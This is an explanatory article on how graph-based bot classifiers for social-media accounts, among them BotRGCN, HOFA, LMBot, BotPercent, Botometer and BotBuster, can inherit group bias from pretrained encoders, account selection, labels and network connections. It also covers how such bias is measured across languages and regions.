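# Inherited bias in graph-based classifiers of social-media accounts

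## How graph-based account classifiers work and where bias can enter

An account classifier is a model that labels a whole social-media account rather than a single post. The standard example is bot detection, where the classifier uses an account's data to label it "bot", meaning that software runs the account, or "human". Researchers use such classifiers to clean their data before they study, say, an election debate, and platforms use them to find accounts to remove. A missed bot keeps posting, and a person wrongly flagged as a bot may lose the account or be left out of a study of public opinion. These mistakes may fall more heavily on some groups of users than on others, and the cause may lie in materials that the classifier's builders reused from elsewhere.

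Early detectors relied on profile statistics or on the wording of posts. Bot operators adapted by editing their profiles and by mixing stolen tweets in with their own. They have less control over the network around an account, because another user has to accept a friend request before the connection exists. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025), in *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection*, give this as the reason for the growing interest in graph-based methods, which treat accounts as nodes and relationships such as following as edges. (On Twitter, now X, the argument holds only by half: anyone can follow a public account, but nobody can force it to follow back.)

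Many recent designs use a graph neural network (GNN), a model that represents each account by combining its own features with those of the accounts it is connected to. The text features often come from a language model pretrained on large amounts of general text, without bot detection in mind. The classifier learns the rest from accounts that people have already labelled. *Inherited bias* is a difference between groups in the classifier's output that can be traced to these pretrained parts or to the training data. The groups differ in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, region or language.

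### One account's path through BotRGCN

*BotRGCN* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2021) is simple enough to follow from end to end, though better detectors exist. It starts from four kinds of information about a Twitter account: the profile description, the tweets, six numbers (including followers, likes and the length of the screen name) and eleven profile settings, such as whether Twitter has verified the account and whether it still has the default picture. It standardises the numbers and codes each setting as a category.

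A text encoder is a language model that turns text into a list of numbers called an embedding. BotRGCN uses RoBERTa to encode the account's description and tweets separately, then averages the tweet embeddings, so a user who writes in two languages gets one embedding that blends both. Trainable layers turn each of the four kinds of account information into a shorter list, and the model joins these lists end to end to form the account's feature vector.

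Up to this point the classifier has used nothing but the account itself. The neighbours come in through message passing, the step in which a GNN updates an account's representation from its neighbours' representations. BotRGCN keeps the accounts that a user follows apart from the user's followers, and one update is

$$h_i^{\text{new}} = U\,h_i + V\Big(\frac{1}{|F_i|}\sum_{j \in F_i} h_j\Big) + W\Big(\frac{1}{|G_i|}\sum_{k \in G_i} h_k\Big)$$

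Here $i$ is the account in question, and $h_i$ and $h_i^{\text{new}}$ are the lists of numbers that represent it before and after the update. $F_i$ is the set of accounts that $i$ follows, and $j$ is any account in that set. $G_i$ is the set of $i$'s followers, and $k$ is any one of them. $|F_i|$ and $|G_i|$ are the sizes of these sets, so each bracket holds an average. $U$, $V$ and $W$ are tables of weights that training adjusts, and they determine how much of the account's own representation is kept and how much is added from each type of neighbour.

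In a toy example, each account has a single number, and a higher number means more bot-like. Account $i$ starts at 0.2. It follows two accounts, at 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.7, and has one follower, at 0.4. With weights of 0.5 for itself, 0.3 for the accounts it follows and 0.2 for its followers, its new value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.39. If the text encoder places the two followed accounts 0.2 higher, account $i$ ends at 0.45, although nothing in its own profile or posts has changed.

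After two such rounds, the number Feng and colleagues preferred, the account has received information from its neighbours' neighbours. A final layer converts the result into two probabilities, one for bot and one for human. On TwiBot-20, a collection of labelled Twitter accounts, BotRGCN classified 84.6% of the test accounts correctly. When Feng and colleagues removed the feature sets one at a time, performance fell most without the profile settings.

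Many accounts have few or no neighbours. *LGB* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that in TwiBot-22, a later and larger dataset, 30.6% of accounts had no neighbours and another 24.7% had exactly one. For an account with no neighbours, both sums in the formula are empty, so the GNN acts as an ordinary neural network on the account's own features. A group bias in the text features would therefore affect these accounts without being diluted by neighbours' features, whereas a bias in the connections could not affect them at prediction time. Zhou and colleagues also compared a language model with a GNN at each number of neighbours. The language model was more accurate for accounts with none or one, and the GNN was more accurate for accounts with more than two.

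### Pretraining, frozen encoders and fine-tuning

RoBERTa learned from a large body of English text without any human labels. According to the *roberta-base* model card, training hides 15% of the words in a sentence at random, and the model has to predict them from the rest. It picks up information about grammar, topics and people as a by-product of learning to predict the hidden words.

A developer can then either use the language model as a frozen encoder or fine-tune it. A frozen encoder's weights do not change while the classifier trains, so a given tweet keeps the same embedding, and only the later layers learn which features of the embedding are associated with bots. Fine-tuning continues training the language model on labelled examples of the task, so the tweet's embedding changes too.

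Feng and colleagues do not say whether BotRGCN's RoBERTa encoder is frozen or fine-tuned. They write that they adopt a pretrained RoBERTa, and the weights they name as learnable begin with the layer after it. The natural reading is that the encoder is frozen, which would fit common practice at the time. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2023) observed in *LMBot* that text-based bot detectors mostly used frozen language models. But anyone who wants to attribute a group difference in BotRGCN to RoBERTa would have to check the code first.

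Later detectors explicitly fine-tune a language model. Cai and colleagues turned each account into one long text and fine-tuned RoBERTa on it. Their model reached 84.05% accuracy on TwiBot-20 without a graph, compared with 84.42% for the graph-based BotRGCN in the same experiments. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, then fed its output to a GNN.

A classifier can inherit bias from a pretrained encoder whether the encoder is frozen or fine-tuned. A frozen encoder passes on the associations it learned in pretraining, though later layers can learn to ignore those that do not help predict the labels. Fine-tuning can overwrite an association, or strengthen it if the labelled accounts show the same pattern.

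### Four places where bias can enter

Bias can enter this pipeline through the pretraining text, the choice of accounts, the labels and the connections.

There is direct evidence that RoBERTa absorbed stereotypes from its pretraining text. Hugging Face's documentation page, *RoBERTa base model*, shows the model's guesses for the missing last word in a sentence about what a Black woman worked as. The three most probable were "waitress" (22%), "prostitute" (19%) and "maid" (6%). Hugging Face adds that this bias "will also affect all fine-tuned versions of this model". That prediction is too broad to accept without testing, because guessing an occupation is a different task from labelling an account, and a bot classifier may not use the association.

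Bias could also enter through the text encoder. RoBERTa was pretrained on English text, but TwiBot-20 keeps tweets in their original language, so the encoder probably extracts less useful information for users who write in other languages. The text can also introduce regional bias, since Cai and colleagues include the user's profile location in the text they give the language model.

The choice of training accounts shapes the patterns a classifier learns as normal. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021) built TwiBot-20, the dataset used to train BotRGCN, from 40 starting accounts in politics, business, entertainment and sport, including those of Nancy Pelosi, Amazon, Sam Smith and Stephen Curry. They then added accounts up to three steps away through follow relationships. India and the United States were the most frequent locations, while 179 countries appeared fewer than 500 times each. TwiBot-22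 started from the account of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Bots make up about 56% of the labelled accounts in TwiBot-20 and 14% in TwiBot-22, so a classifier trained on TwiBot-20 learns a much higher base rate of bots.

Such choices probably carry through to the predictions. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays et al. (2023) found that shallow decision trees, which apply a handful of yes-or-no rules, came close to the best detectors on most available datasets. Classifiers trained on one or even several of the datasets did poorly on datasets they had not seen. Hays et al. conclude that the predictions depend heavily on how each dataset was collected and labelled, rather than on basic differences between bots and humans. In a smaller test in *TwiBot-20*, a graph-based detector trained on only one of the four interest domains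 did worse on the full test set than the same detector trained on all four. But a single domain also supplies fewer training accounts, so selection does not explain the whole drop.

Labels are the third entry point for bias. The TwiBot-20 paper calls annotation in this field "particularly difficult and prone to bias". The researchers hired annotators through a crowdsourcing company, gave them a list of typical bot traits, such as repeated tweets, irrelevant links and heavy automation, and assigned five annotators to each account. If four of the five agreed, the researchers used that label. In doubtful cases, they sent the user a direct message and judged the reply, or discussed the account among themselves until they agreed. They labelled all Twitter-verified accounts as human without further checks.

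The verification rule may introduce bias because verification is also one of the eleven profile settings that BotRGCN receives as input. The classifier will almost certainly learn to treat verified accounts as human. If Twitter verified people in some countries or professions more readily than in others, the groups with fewer verified members would get less protection from being misclassified as bots. This is a conjecture, but a researcher could check it with the existing dataset.

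In one check on the quality of the labels in *TwiBot-20*, Feng and colleagues scored each screen name by how common its pairs of neighbouring characters were among all 229,573 screen names in the dataset, on the theory that bots often have random names. Accounts labelled "bot" scored slightly lower, which they took as support for the labels. But a name from a language with few speakers in the sample will also score low. Their example of a random string begins with the first seven letters of Abolfazl, an Iranian given name, followed by eight digits.

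Who does the labelling may also matter. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) reports an experiment in which native English speakers were significantly better at spotting bots than non-native speakers. But the sample was only 86 people, and the 14 with less education did nearly eight times as well as the other 72, an odd result that suggests caution. The participants also did not annotate any of the datasets discussed here.

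Sometimes classifiers produce the labels. For *TwiBot-22*, a dataset of a million accounts, Feng, Tan and colleagues asked experts to label only 1,000. They trained seven detectors on part of these, four of them neural networks that encode accounts in the manner of BotRGCN, and added eight hand-written rules. Software then merged the votes, and a small network trained on the merged votes produced the final labels. These matched the experts on 90.5% of the expert-labelled accounts held back for testing, better than the standard the researchers ascribe to TwiBot-20's crowdsourced labels. The weakness is circularity. If BotRGCN's way of encoding accounts disadvantages some group, the labels may reproduce part of that disadvantage, and later classifiers trained on them will learn it as correct.

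Connections matter because of homophily, the tendency of connected accounts to share a trait or a label. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan measure it as the share of edges that join two accounts with the same label. If 90 of 100 edges join human to human or bot to bot, the homophily ratio is 0.9. Many graph-based detectors depend on a high ratio, because a neighbour's features are then a good clue to an account's label. But the ratio can be low. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan cite a large study of the Chinese network Renren, in which fake accounts were often embedded in communities of real users. HOFA, a later detector, was designed to handle bots that disguise themselves through their connections.

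For group bias, though, the relevant homophily is in the sensitive attribute. People tend to follow others who share their language or region, so an average over neighbours reveals a user's group even when the user's own profile does not. An encoder's error on one language also spreads among users of that language. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*, warn that GNNs can both inherit and magnify societal bias in the training data. The recorded graph is also only a sample of the real one. Cai and colleagues point out that Twitter's interface gave researchers 20 randomly chosen neighbours per query.

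### Measuring a group difference

Three measures of group difference recur in this literature. Each compares a rate between two groups, and for bot detection "positive" means "bot".

Here, the demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the share of accounts flagged as bots. It does not measure whether the flags are correct. If 10% of the accounts in one group and 20% in the other are bots, a perfect classifier has a gap of 10 percentage points.

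The equal opportunity gap is the difference between groups in the true positive rate, which is the share of actual bots that the classifier detects. This rate is TP/(TP + FN), where TP is the number of bots detected and FN is the number missed.

The false-positive gap is the difference between groups in the share of humans wrongly flagged as bots. This share is FP/(FP + TN), where FP is the number of humans flagged and TN is the number not flagged. The gap matters most to users who fear losing an account by mistake.

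In a hypothetical example, two groups each contain 1,000 human accounts and 200 bots. The classifier flags 20 humans in group A and 50 in group B, so the false-positive rates are 2% and 5%, a gap of 3 percentage points. A human in group B is two and a half times as likely to be flagged as a human in group A. The classifier also misses 50 bots in group A and 20 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
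|---|---|---|---|
| Humans flagged as bots | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 3 points (false-positive gap) |
| Bots found | 150 of 200 (75%) | 180 of 200 (90%) | 15 points (equal opportunity gap) |
| All accounts flagged | 170 of 1,200 (14.2%) | 230 of 1,200 (19.2%) | 5 points (demographic parity gap) |
| Accounts labelled correctly | 1,130 of 1,200 (94.2%) | 1,130 of 1,200 (94.2%) | 0 |

Accuracy is the same in both groups because it combines the two kinds of error. The classifier makes 70 mistakes in each group, but most in group A are missed bots, while most in group B are people wrongly labelled as bots. A single accuracy figure for a whole test set, such as BotRGCN's 84.6%, is even less informative because it does not separate the groups.

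Faulty labels can hide a gap even from someone who looks for it. Suppose the annotators had wrongly labeled 30 of the 50 flagged humans in group B as bots. Group B would then appear to have 970 humans, of whom the classifier flags 20, or 2.1%. The measured gap would fall from 3 points to about 0.1, and the 30 mislabeled people would count as correctly detected bots.

Small test sets also make bias harder to detect. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 2% of humans in one group and 5% in another. With 1,000 humans in each group, the difference has a 95% margin of error of about 1.6 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain it. TwiBot-20's test set holds a tenth of its 11,826 labelled accounts, including roughly 520 humans. If they were split into two equal groups, the margin would be a little over 3 points, and the same gap could be noise. Most real groups make up less than half of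 a dataset, so the margin would usually be even wider.

### Tracing a difference to its source

A measured gap shows that a classifier treats groups differently, but not why. People in one group may post more links or automate more of their tweets, and so resemble bots on any reasonable criterion. Or the designers may have picked a feature that varies between languages, such as the length of the screen name. Calling the bias inherited also requires a comparison in which only the suspected source changes and the gap changes with it.

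The change needed to test for bias depends on its suspected source. If the source is the labels, new annotators would relabel the same accounts and the researcher would retrain the same model. If it is the choice of accounts, the researcher would redraw the training sample and keep the test accounts fixed. If it is the connections, the researcher could remove the edges or replace the GNN with a network that ignores them. Training also involves chance, so a single pair of runs proves little. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, BotRGCN's accuracy on TwiBot-20 had a standard deviation of 0.6 points over five runs, and a rate computed on one small group will usually vary more.

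Detector papers already contain similar experiments. Feng and colleagues replaced the graph component of BotRGCN with a plain network that uses no edges, left out each feature set in turn, and reported the effect on overall performance. Scoring the same runs separately for each group of users would have shown whether the connections or the text widened any gap between groups.

Pretraining text is the hardest source of bias to isolate. Cai and colleagues combined four language models with four GNNs. With one of the GNNs, accuracy on TwiBot-20 ranged from 76.5% with the language model T5 to 84.5% with DeBERTa, so the choice of language model matters. But T5 and DeBERTa differ in both architecture and pretraining text, and either could explain a change in the gap between groups when one model replaces the other. A cleaner test would be to continue pretraining copies of one language model on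 different text, then train the same classifier with each copy on the same labelled accounts.

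## HOFA, BotPercent and LMBot, three bot detectors whose authors warn of inherited bias

In 2023, researchers published three bot detectors and warned that each might inherit biases from its components. The strongest warning is in *HOFA*, where Ye, He and colleagues (2023) wrote that their detector "would inevitably inherit bias and stereotype" from its language model and its GNN. Tan, Feng and colleagues (2023) wrote in *BotPercent* that their system "may inherit the biases of its constituents", and Cai and colleagues made a similarly hedged claim about LMBot. Each warning appears in a short ethics statement, alongside advice that the detector should not make the final decision about an account.

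### What the warnings rest on

The three papers cite six works in total. All three cite StereoSet, a test for stereotypes in pretrained language models; a 2021 paper by Liang and colleagues on social bias in language models; and EDITS, a 2022 method by Dong and colleagues for reducing data bias in GNNs. Tan and colleagues also cite *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a critique of large language models. Ye and colleagues also cite a 2022 paper on sensitive attributes leaking through GNNs and a 2023 paper that traces political bias from pretraining text to finished text classifiers.

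These works give good reason to expect bias in the components, but none of them studies a bot detector, so it is an assumption that a biased component leads to biased bot labels. The warnings in HOFA, BotPercent and LMBot are also not independent, because Zhaoxuan Tan and Minnan Luo co-wrote all three papers.

None of the three papers gives errors by user group. Ye and colleagues report accuracy, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of bots and the share of humans labelled correctly) and the F1 score, which falls when a detector misses many bots or flags many humans. Cai and colleagues report accuracy and F1. Tan and colleagues compare communities of users by their estimated share of bots, not by error rate. The papers that introduced TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22 have no breakdown by sensitive attribute either. These five papers date from 2021 to 2023, and a paper on a newer detector, published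 in 2025 or 2026, may include such a breakdown.

### HOFA: smoothing and sharpening along links

Ye and colleagues set out to solve a different problem. A bot can follow many real people, and a GNN that averages over neighbours will then make the bot look human. In MGTAB-22, a Twitter dataset with 10,199 labelled accounts, they computed the share of each bot's neighbours that were also bots. Many bots had a low share. They then sorted the bots into four groups by this share and tested a graph convolutional network (GCN), a basic GNN that treats all neighbours alike. The GCN was less accurate on bots with mostly human neighbours.

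Those bots might be better made, with more convincing profiles as well as more human contacts. To test this, Ye and colleagues ran a second experiment on Cresci-2015, an older dataset in which bots rarely had links to humans. They added such links and left everything else unchanged. On the altered graph, the GCN labelled 75.2% of accounts correctly, while a plain neural network that ignored the links reached 88.2%. The added links must have caused much of the GCN's loss of accuracy.

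A detector's errors can therefore depend on an account's neighbours. The experiment on MGTAB-22 does not show whether these errors fall more heavily on a demographic group, because its four groups of bots differ in their contacts and nobody compared them by language, region or gender. It also concerns missed bots, whereas false flags are more worrying for users. The same averaging should make a person whose neighbours are mostly bots look more like a bot. If bots target the speakers of one language more than others, those speakers might face more false flags, but this remains to be tested.

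To counter the disguise, HOFA first trains a small neural network to separate bots from humans using only each account's own features, not its links. It then adds a link from each account to the account with the most similar representation in that network. Adding more than one link per account worsened the results, probably because the extra links joined less similar accounts.

The second step gives every link a weight between −1 and 1:

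$$\alpha_{uv} = \tanh\big(g \cdot [q_u, k_v]\big)$$

Here $u$ is the account that HOFA is updating and $v$ is a neighbour. The lists of numbers $q_u$ and $k_v$ are computed from the two accounts' current representations, and the square brackets join them into one list. $g$ is a list of trained weights, and tanh maps the result to between −1 and 1. HOFA multiplies each neighbour's contribution by the resulting weight. A positive weight smooths, making the linked accounts' representations more alike, and a negative weight sharpens the difference between them.

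Suppose a bot has the value 0.9, a human has 0.2, and each adds the weight times the other's value to its own. With a weight of 0.5, they end at 1.0 and 0.65, and the difference between them shrinks from 0.7 to 0.35. With a weight of −0.5, they end at 0.8 and −0.25, and the difference grows to 1.05.

During training, HOFA applies a penalty of $\max(0,\, 1 - \bar\alpha_{uv}\, y_{uv})$ to each link between two labelled accounts, where $\bar\alpha_{uv}$ is the link's average weight across the layers and $y_{uv}$ is 1 if the labels match and −1 if they differ. For a link between a bot and a human, the penalty is 1.4 at a weight of 0.4, but only 0.1 at a weight of −0.9. HOFA reached 82.3% accuracy on TwiBot-20. Replacing the weights with a plain average lowered this by 4.3 points, while leaving out the added links lowered it by 0.4.

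The negative weights complicate the claim that HOFA inevitably inherits bias. In BotRGCN, if the text encoder makes one group's accounts look slightly more bot-like, their neighbours could look more bot-like too. In HOFA, a negative weight reverses the error, so the neighbours may look slightly more human. The encoder probably still has some effect on the output, but the direction is hard to predict from a test of the encoder alone. HOFA's encoder also has a narrow role on TwiBot-20, where it processes profile descriptions but no tweets.

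Faulty labels may matter more in HOFA because they also affect training through the penalty. If annotators mistook a person for a bot, training pushes the weights on links to that person's human friends towards −1, and HOFA learns to sharpen differences that do not exist. If annotators made this mistake more often with one group, the weights on that group's links would be distorted most.

### LMBot: a language model that learns from a graph

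LMBot relies much more on its language model. Cai and colleagues wanted a detector that could classify an account without fetching its neighbours, because fetching them is slow. For 20 new users, they estimated that downloading 552 neighbours would take 400 seconds, while running the language model alone would take 60 milliseconds. They first fine-tune RoBERTa on the account texts. A GNN then learns from RoBERTa's embeddings and the links between accounts. Next, RoBERTa trains again, giving equal weight to the original labels and the GNN's estimated probabilities. The last two steps repeat until the results stop improving.

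RoBERTa trained in this way reached 85.6% accuracy on TwiBot-20, compared with 84.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, and its predictions matched the GNN's on 95.8% of accounts. The training had evidently transferred some of what the GNN had learned.

As a result, a bias in the connections may affect even accounts without neighbours, which it could not do in BotRGCN. If the GNN rated users in one country as suspicious because of the accounts around them, RoBERTa could learn to associate suspicion with the country's name, which appears in the profile location, and then rate a user with no connections as suspicious too. Comparing the two versions of RoBERTa would be a good test, because they differ only in what they learned from the GNN. A wider false-positive gap in the second version would suggest that the bias came from the graph.

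LMBot's accuracy fell by 2.8 points when Cai and colleagues removed the tweets, and by 14.3 points when they removed the profile data, which include the username, location and number of followers. A search for bias in LMBot should therefore probably start with the profile data. Text length may also be a problem, because RoBERTa accepts at most 512 tokens, or word pieces, and its English-trained vocabulary tends to split other languages into more tokens. Fewer tweets would then fit for users who write in those languages.

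### BotPercent and the apparent differences between countries

Tan and colleagues built BotPercent to estimate the share of bots in a community. It combines two models that use profile statistics, two language models (RoBERTa and T5) and four GNNs, all trained on nine merged datasets totalling 1.2 million accounts. The confidence of such models often exceeds their accuracy, so BotPercent rescales their scores to make, for example, about 70% of the accounts it scores at 70% bots. It rescales the scores for all users together, so they could still be too high for one group and too low for another.

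Tan and colleagues come closest to comparing groups when they estimate the share of bots among sampled followers of presidents and prime ministers in different countries. The United States had the highest share, and other English-speaking countries were generally above average. Argentina, France and Nigeria had the lowest shares, which the researchers take as a sign of more authentic debate there. But a detector that flags English-speaking users too readily, or misses bots that write in French or Spanish, would produce the same pattern. Nobody can tell these explanations apart without reliable labels for accounts in each country.

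Some of BotPercent's input features make the second explanation plausible. One sorts the characters in user names into 105 Unicode groups, which reveals whether a name is in Arabic or Cyrillic script, for example. Another counts capital letters, which many scripts do not have. A third scores the sentiment of the profile description with VADER, which was made for English. The designers chose these features, so a bias in them would not come from pretraining, but how much each feature counts towards the label "bot" depends on the training accounts. In BotPercent's final combination, the two models that use such features received a total weight of 1.13, compared with 0.85 for the GNNs and 0.82 for the language models.

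Tan and colleagues say that people who have not been active on the platform for long are more likely to be flagged, but they give no figure.

They also tested how far detectors depend on Twitter's verification mark, using communities in which exactly half of the accounts were bots. BotRGCN estimated that 0.01% of accounts were bots when they marked every account as verified, and 84% when they marked every account as unverified. BotPercent's estimates changed much less, from 48% to 60%. Verification thus dominated BotRGCN's decisions, which supports half of the conjecture about verification and group bias. The other half, that Twitter verified some groups more readily than others, needs separate evidence.

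### What the TwiBot benchmarks record about users

HOFA, LMBot and BotPercent were all trained on TwiBot-20, and BotPercent also used TwiBot-22. For TwiBot-20, Feng and colleagues required annotators to be active Twitter users, read guidelines and answer more than 80% of the test questions correctly. They mention no language requirement, although the tweets are in many languages. Annotators could hardly judge the first criterion on their list, a lack of relevance and originality, in tweets they couldn't read. The researchers also discarded accounts on which their team could not agree. If accounts from some countries were harder to judge, they would be missing from both the training and test data.

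For TwiBot-22, Feng and colleagues tried to collect a more varied set of users. At each step they picked one characteristic, such as the number of followers, and selected neighbours with high, low and random values, or neighbours who differed strongly from the current user. The seven characteristics they used were the account's age, its numbers of followers, followed accounts, tweets and lists, whether it was verified, and whether it linked to a homepage. None of these is demographic, although *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) describes the method as a way to "capture a wide demographic of users". For example, a set of accounts with follower counts from 10 to 10 million can still come mostly from a few countries.

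The same 2025 paper repeats the claim that TwiBot-22's labels are 10.5% more accurate than TwiBot-20's. This figure seems to come from a misunderstanding. It is the difference between the TwiBot-22 labels' 90.5% match with experts' labels and an 80% "standard" for TwiBot-20, which appears to be the pass mark for individual annotators rather than a measurement of the final labels. The 90.5% is also based on only 200 accounts, so it has a margin of error of about 4 points. A separate check provides better evidence that TwiBot-22's labels are more accurate. Six researchers judged 500 accounts from each dataset and agreed more often with the TwiBot-22 labels.

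The experts who labelled the 1,000 accounts by hand were 17 members of the researchers' own group. For all other accounts, the labelling software dropped the 40% of each classifier's predictions that were least certain. If the classifiers were less certain about users of a particular language, those users' labels would be based on fewer votes. Circular labels may also inflate some detectors' scores. BotRGCN labelled 79.7% of accounts correctly on TwiBot-22's ordinary test set, but only 48.8% when Tan and colleagues tested it on the expert-labelled accounts. Differences in training may explain part of this drop.

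Neither dataset has a field for gender, age or race. Both include the location that users enter in their profiles, and TwiBot-22 also records the language of each tweet, so a comparison by region or language was possible. TwiBot-22 is also large enough for one. A tenth of its 860,057 accounts labelled human makes a test set of about 86,000, in which a group with a 1% share would have about 860 people. The main obstacle to such a comparison is the quality of the labels.

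### Detectors that learn how a dataset was made

Hays, Schutzman and three co-authors used shallow decision trees to show which data-collection habits a detector can pick up. Each tree used at most four yes-or-no questions about an account. On Cresci-2017, a widely used dataset, just asking whether the account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake" gave 98% accuracy. The human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, for which researchers had looked for people who used that word. Asking whether the account had liked more than 16 tweets worked equally well, but that rule would classify any person who seldom likes tweets as a bot.

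On TwiBot-20, the best single question was whether Twitter had verified the account. It gave 82% accuracy, 5 percentage points below the best published detector. Hays and Schutzman suspect this is partly because data collection started from famous accounts and verified users were automatically labelled "human".

They then tested whether such knowledge transfers. For each dataset in turn, they trained a random forest, a combination of many decision trees, on the nine others. A balanced accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

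| Dataset | Questions per account | Accuracy of the simple tree | Shortfall against the best detector | Balanced accuracy after training on the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwiBot-20 | 1 | 82% | 5 points | 55% |
| Cresci-2017 | 1 | 98% | 2 points | 84% |
| Midterm-2018 | 1 | 97% | 1 point | 77% |
| Caverlee-2011 | up to 2 | 91% | 8 points | 57% |
| RTbust-2019 | up to 4 | 71% | 22 points | 53% |

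The higher figures for Cresci-2017 and Midterm-2018 probably reflect shared accounts or similar collection methods. A random forest trained on TwiBot-20 alone had a balanced accuracy of 72% on new accounts from that dataset, but only 49% to 56% on the nine other datasets. If it had learned to recognize automation in general, its accuracy on those datasets should have been higher.

These forests used only four counts, such as followers and tweets, so a GNN might do better. In Feng and colleagues' transfer test, which trained detectors on one part of TwiBot-22 and tested them on another, BotRGCN had the best average. But all parts of TwiBot-22 share one labelling process, so a detector that learned that process's quirks would also do well.

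Annotators' politics may also affect their labels. Hays and Schutzman cite two studies from 2021 in which people were more likely to take an account for a bot if they disagreed with its opinions. If annotators share a political leaning, a classifier trained on their labels could flag more humans on the other side as bots.

Merging datasets can introduce language bias. Hays and Schutzman found that a simple decision tree could usually identify which of seven collections a spam account came from, partly because the bots in one collection often tweeted in Italian. The merged data used to train BotPercent include that collection and others with many Italian users, some labelled human and some labelled bot. Whether Italian counts for or against a user therefore depends on which projects supplied the accounts. A researcher could test for this bias by retraining BotPercent without the Italian collections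 and comparing how often the two versions flag Italian-speaking humans in TwiBot-22.

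## Botometer and BotBuster, two bot detectors tested across languages

Two research teams have tested Botometer and BotBuster by comparing each detector's errors on English-language accounts with its errors on other accounts. Neither detector is a GNN. Botometer combines several classifiers that use hand-designed features of an account's profile, tweets and network, while BotBuster ignores connections between accounts. The tests can therefore reveal group differences that come from text, training accounts or labels, but not from message passing.

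### Botometer on German and American politicians

Botometer, a tool from Indiana University, scored Twitter accounts from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bot-like accounts. Social scientists once used it more than any other bot detector. It is now mainly of historical interest, since the Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *Botometer* lists the project as "put to rest".

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, requested scores from Botometer's third version for 4,134 accounts every day for three months in 2019. The accounts included 516 German members of parliament, 502 members of the US Congress, 928 bots that mostly tweeted in English and 27 that tweeted in German. The other 2,161 came from a dataset that Botometer's developers had used to train it. The politicians should have been easy to tell apart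 from the bots, because they used their official accounts and most of the bots' profiles said they were bots.

One measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human. Guessing gives 0.5. Botometer reached 0.93 in separating the American politicians from the 928 bots, but only 0.77 in separating the German politicians from the same bots. Because the bots were the same, the drop must come from Botometer giving the German politicians more bot-like scores. With the 27 German bots, the AUC was 0.76, though such a small sample leaves a range of 0.70 to 0.83.

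Many studies turned the scores into labels with a fixed threshold, which ranged from 0.43 to 0.76. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser applied the 0.76 threshold to a simulated population in which 15% of accounts were bots. With the German politicians as the humans, only 24% of the flagged accounts were bots, and Botometer missed about 90% of all bots. In a population of 100,000, that would mean roughly 1,500 detected bots and 4,750 wrongly flagged humans. Most flags are wrong even though the false-positive rate is only 5% to 6%, because humans make up 85% of the population and Botometer detects few of the bots.

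Rauchfleisch and Kaiser do not give the matching figures for the American politicians, but they do report that 7.4% of the German politicians (about 38 people) and 0.6% of the Americans (about 3) had scores on both sides of the threshold during the three months. The label given to these accounts could depend on the day a researcher collected the data.

Language may not have caused the gap. Botometer's developers suggested in *Detection of Novel Social Bots* (2020) that some of the German accounts were partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians above the threshold and found one plausible case, a politician whose Facebook posts also went out on Twitter. Most of the others had barely tweeted. German politicians may have used Twitter less than American ones, and Botometer may have given high bot scores to accounts that rarely tweeted, whatever their language. Comparing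 German and American politicians who tweeted equally often would separate the effect of language from that of low activity.

The results above come from Botometer's "universal" score, which leaves out English-specific features. With Botometer's English score, the AUC for German politicians and the mostly English bots rose to 0.82, while the AUC for German politicians and German bots fell to 0.68. The English features may have made German text look human, whoever wrote it. That would protect German politicians from false flags and help German bots escape detection, but 27 bots are too few to confirm this explanation.

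A fourth version of Botometer followed in 2020. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser considered it better overall but wrote that its training data for languages other than English were still inadequate.

### How much bot research relies on English

Many bot detectors are trained mainly on English posts from X. For *FATe of Bots*, a study of fairness, accountability and transparency in bot detection, Ng, Pan and colleagues (2025) followed citations from a well-known article on social bots and collected 51 papers from 2015 to 2024 that introduced a detector. Forty-eight used data from X, and 43 used mainly English posts. The exceptions include a detector for Italian retweet bots, two for fake accounts that covered the Chinese network Renren, and two that use only the timing of posts and so work in any language.

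The survey probably overstates the dominance of English, because Ng and colleagues kept only papers written in English and would have missed work published in Spanish or Chinese. The survey's language categories are also coarse. It counts BotRGCN as an English-language detector, although the tweets in TwiBot-20 are in many languages.

*Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, reports that many models for languages other than English still rely on classifiers trained on English. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) introduces a detector trained on English-language Twitter accounts from 2017 and 2018. Its limitations section cites the FATe analysis's single test of BotBuster as evidence that detectors trained on English perform unevenly on other languages.

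### BotBuster's accuracy by language

Ng and Carley (2023), in *BotBuster*, divided the work among small models called experts. Separate experts assess the username, the screen name, the profile description, the account's statistics and the posts, and a further network decides how much weight each expert gets. The experts for text fine-tune BERT, a pretrained language model. Before any of this, BotBuster applies two fixed rules. It labels verified Twitter accounts as human, and it labels accounts with "bot" in their profile information as bots. (If the second rule matches any string of letters, as Ng and Carley's example "xxUpdateBot" suggests, it would also catch a person named Talbot.)

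For *FATe of Bots*, the same two researchers and their co-authors tested a 2025 version of BotBuster with an added module for multilingual text. They ran it on nine collections of labelled accounts from a public repository and split the users into an English group, with at least 80% of their tweets in English, and a group of everyone else. Averaged over the nine collections, BotBuster labelled 98.7% of the English group correctly and 96.9% of the others. Its error rate was therefore more than twice as high for the second group, at 3.1% against 1.3%.

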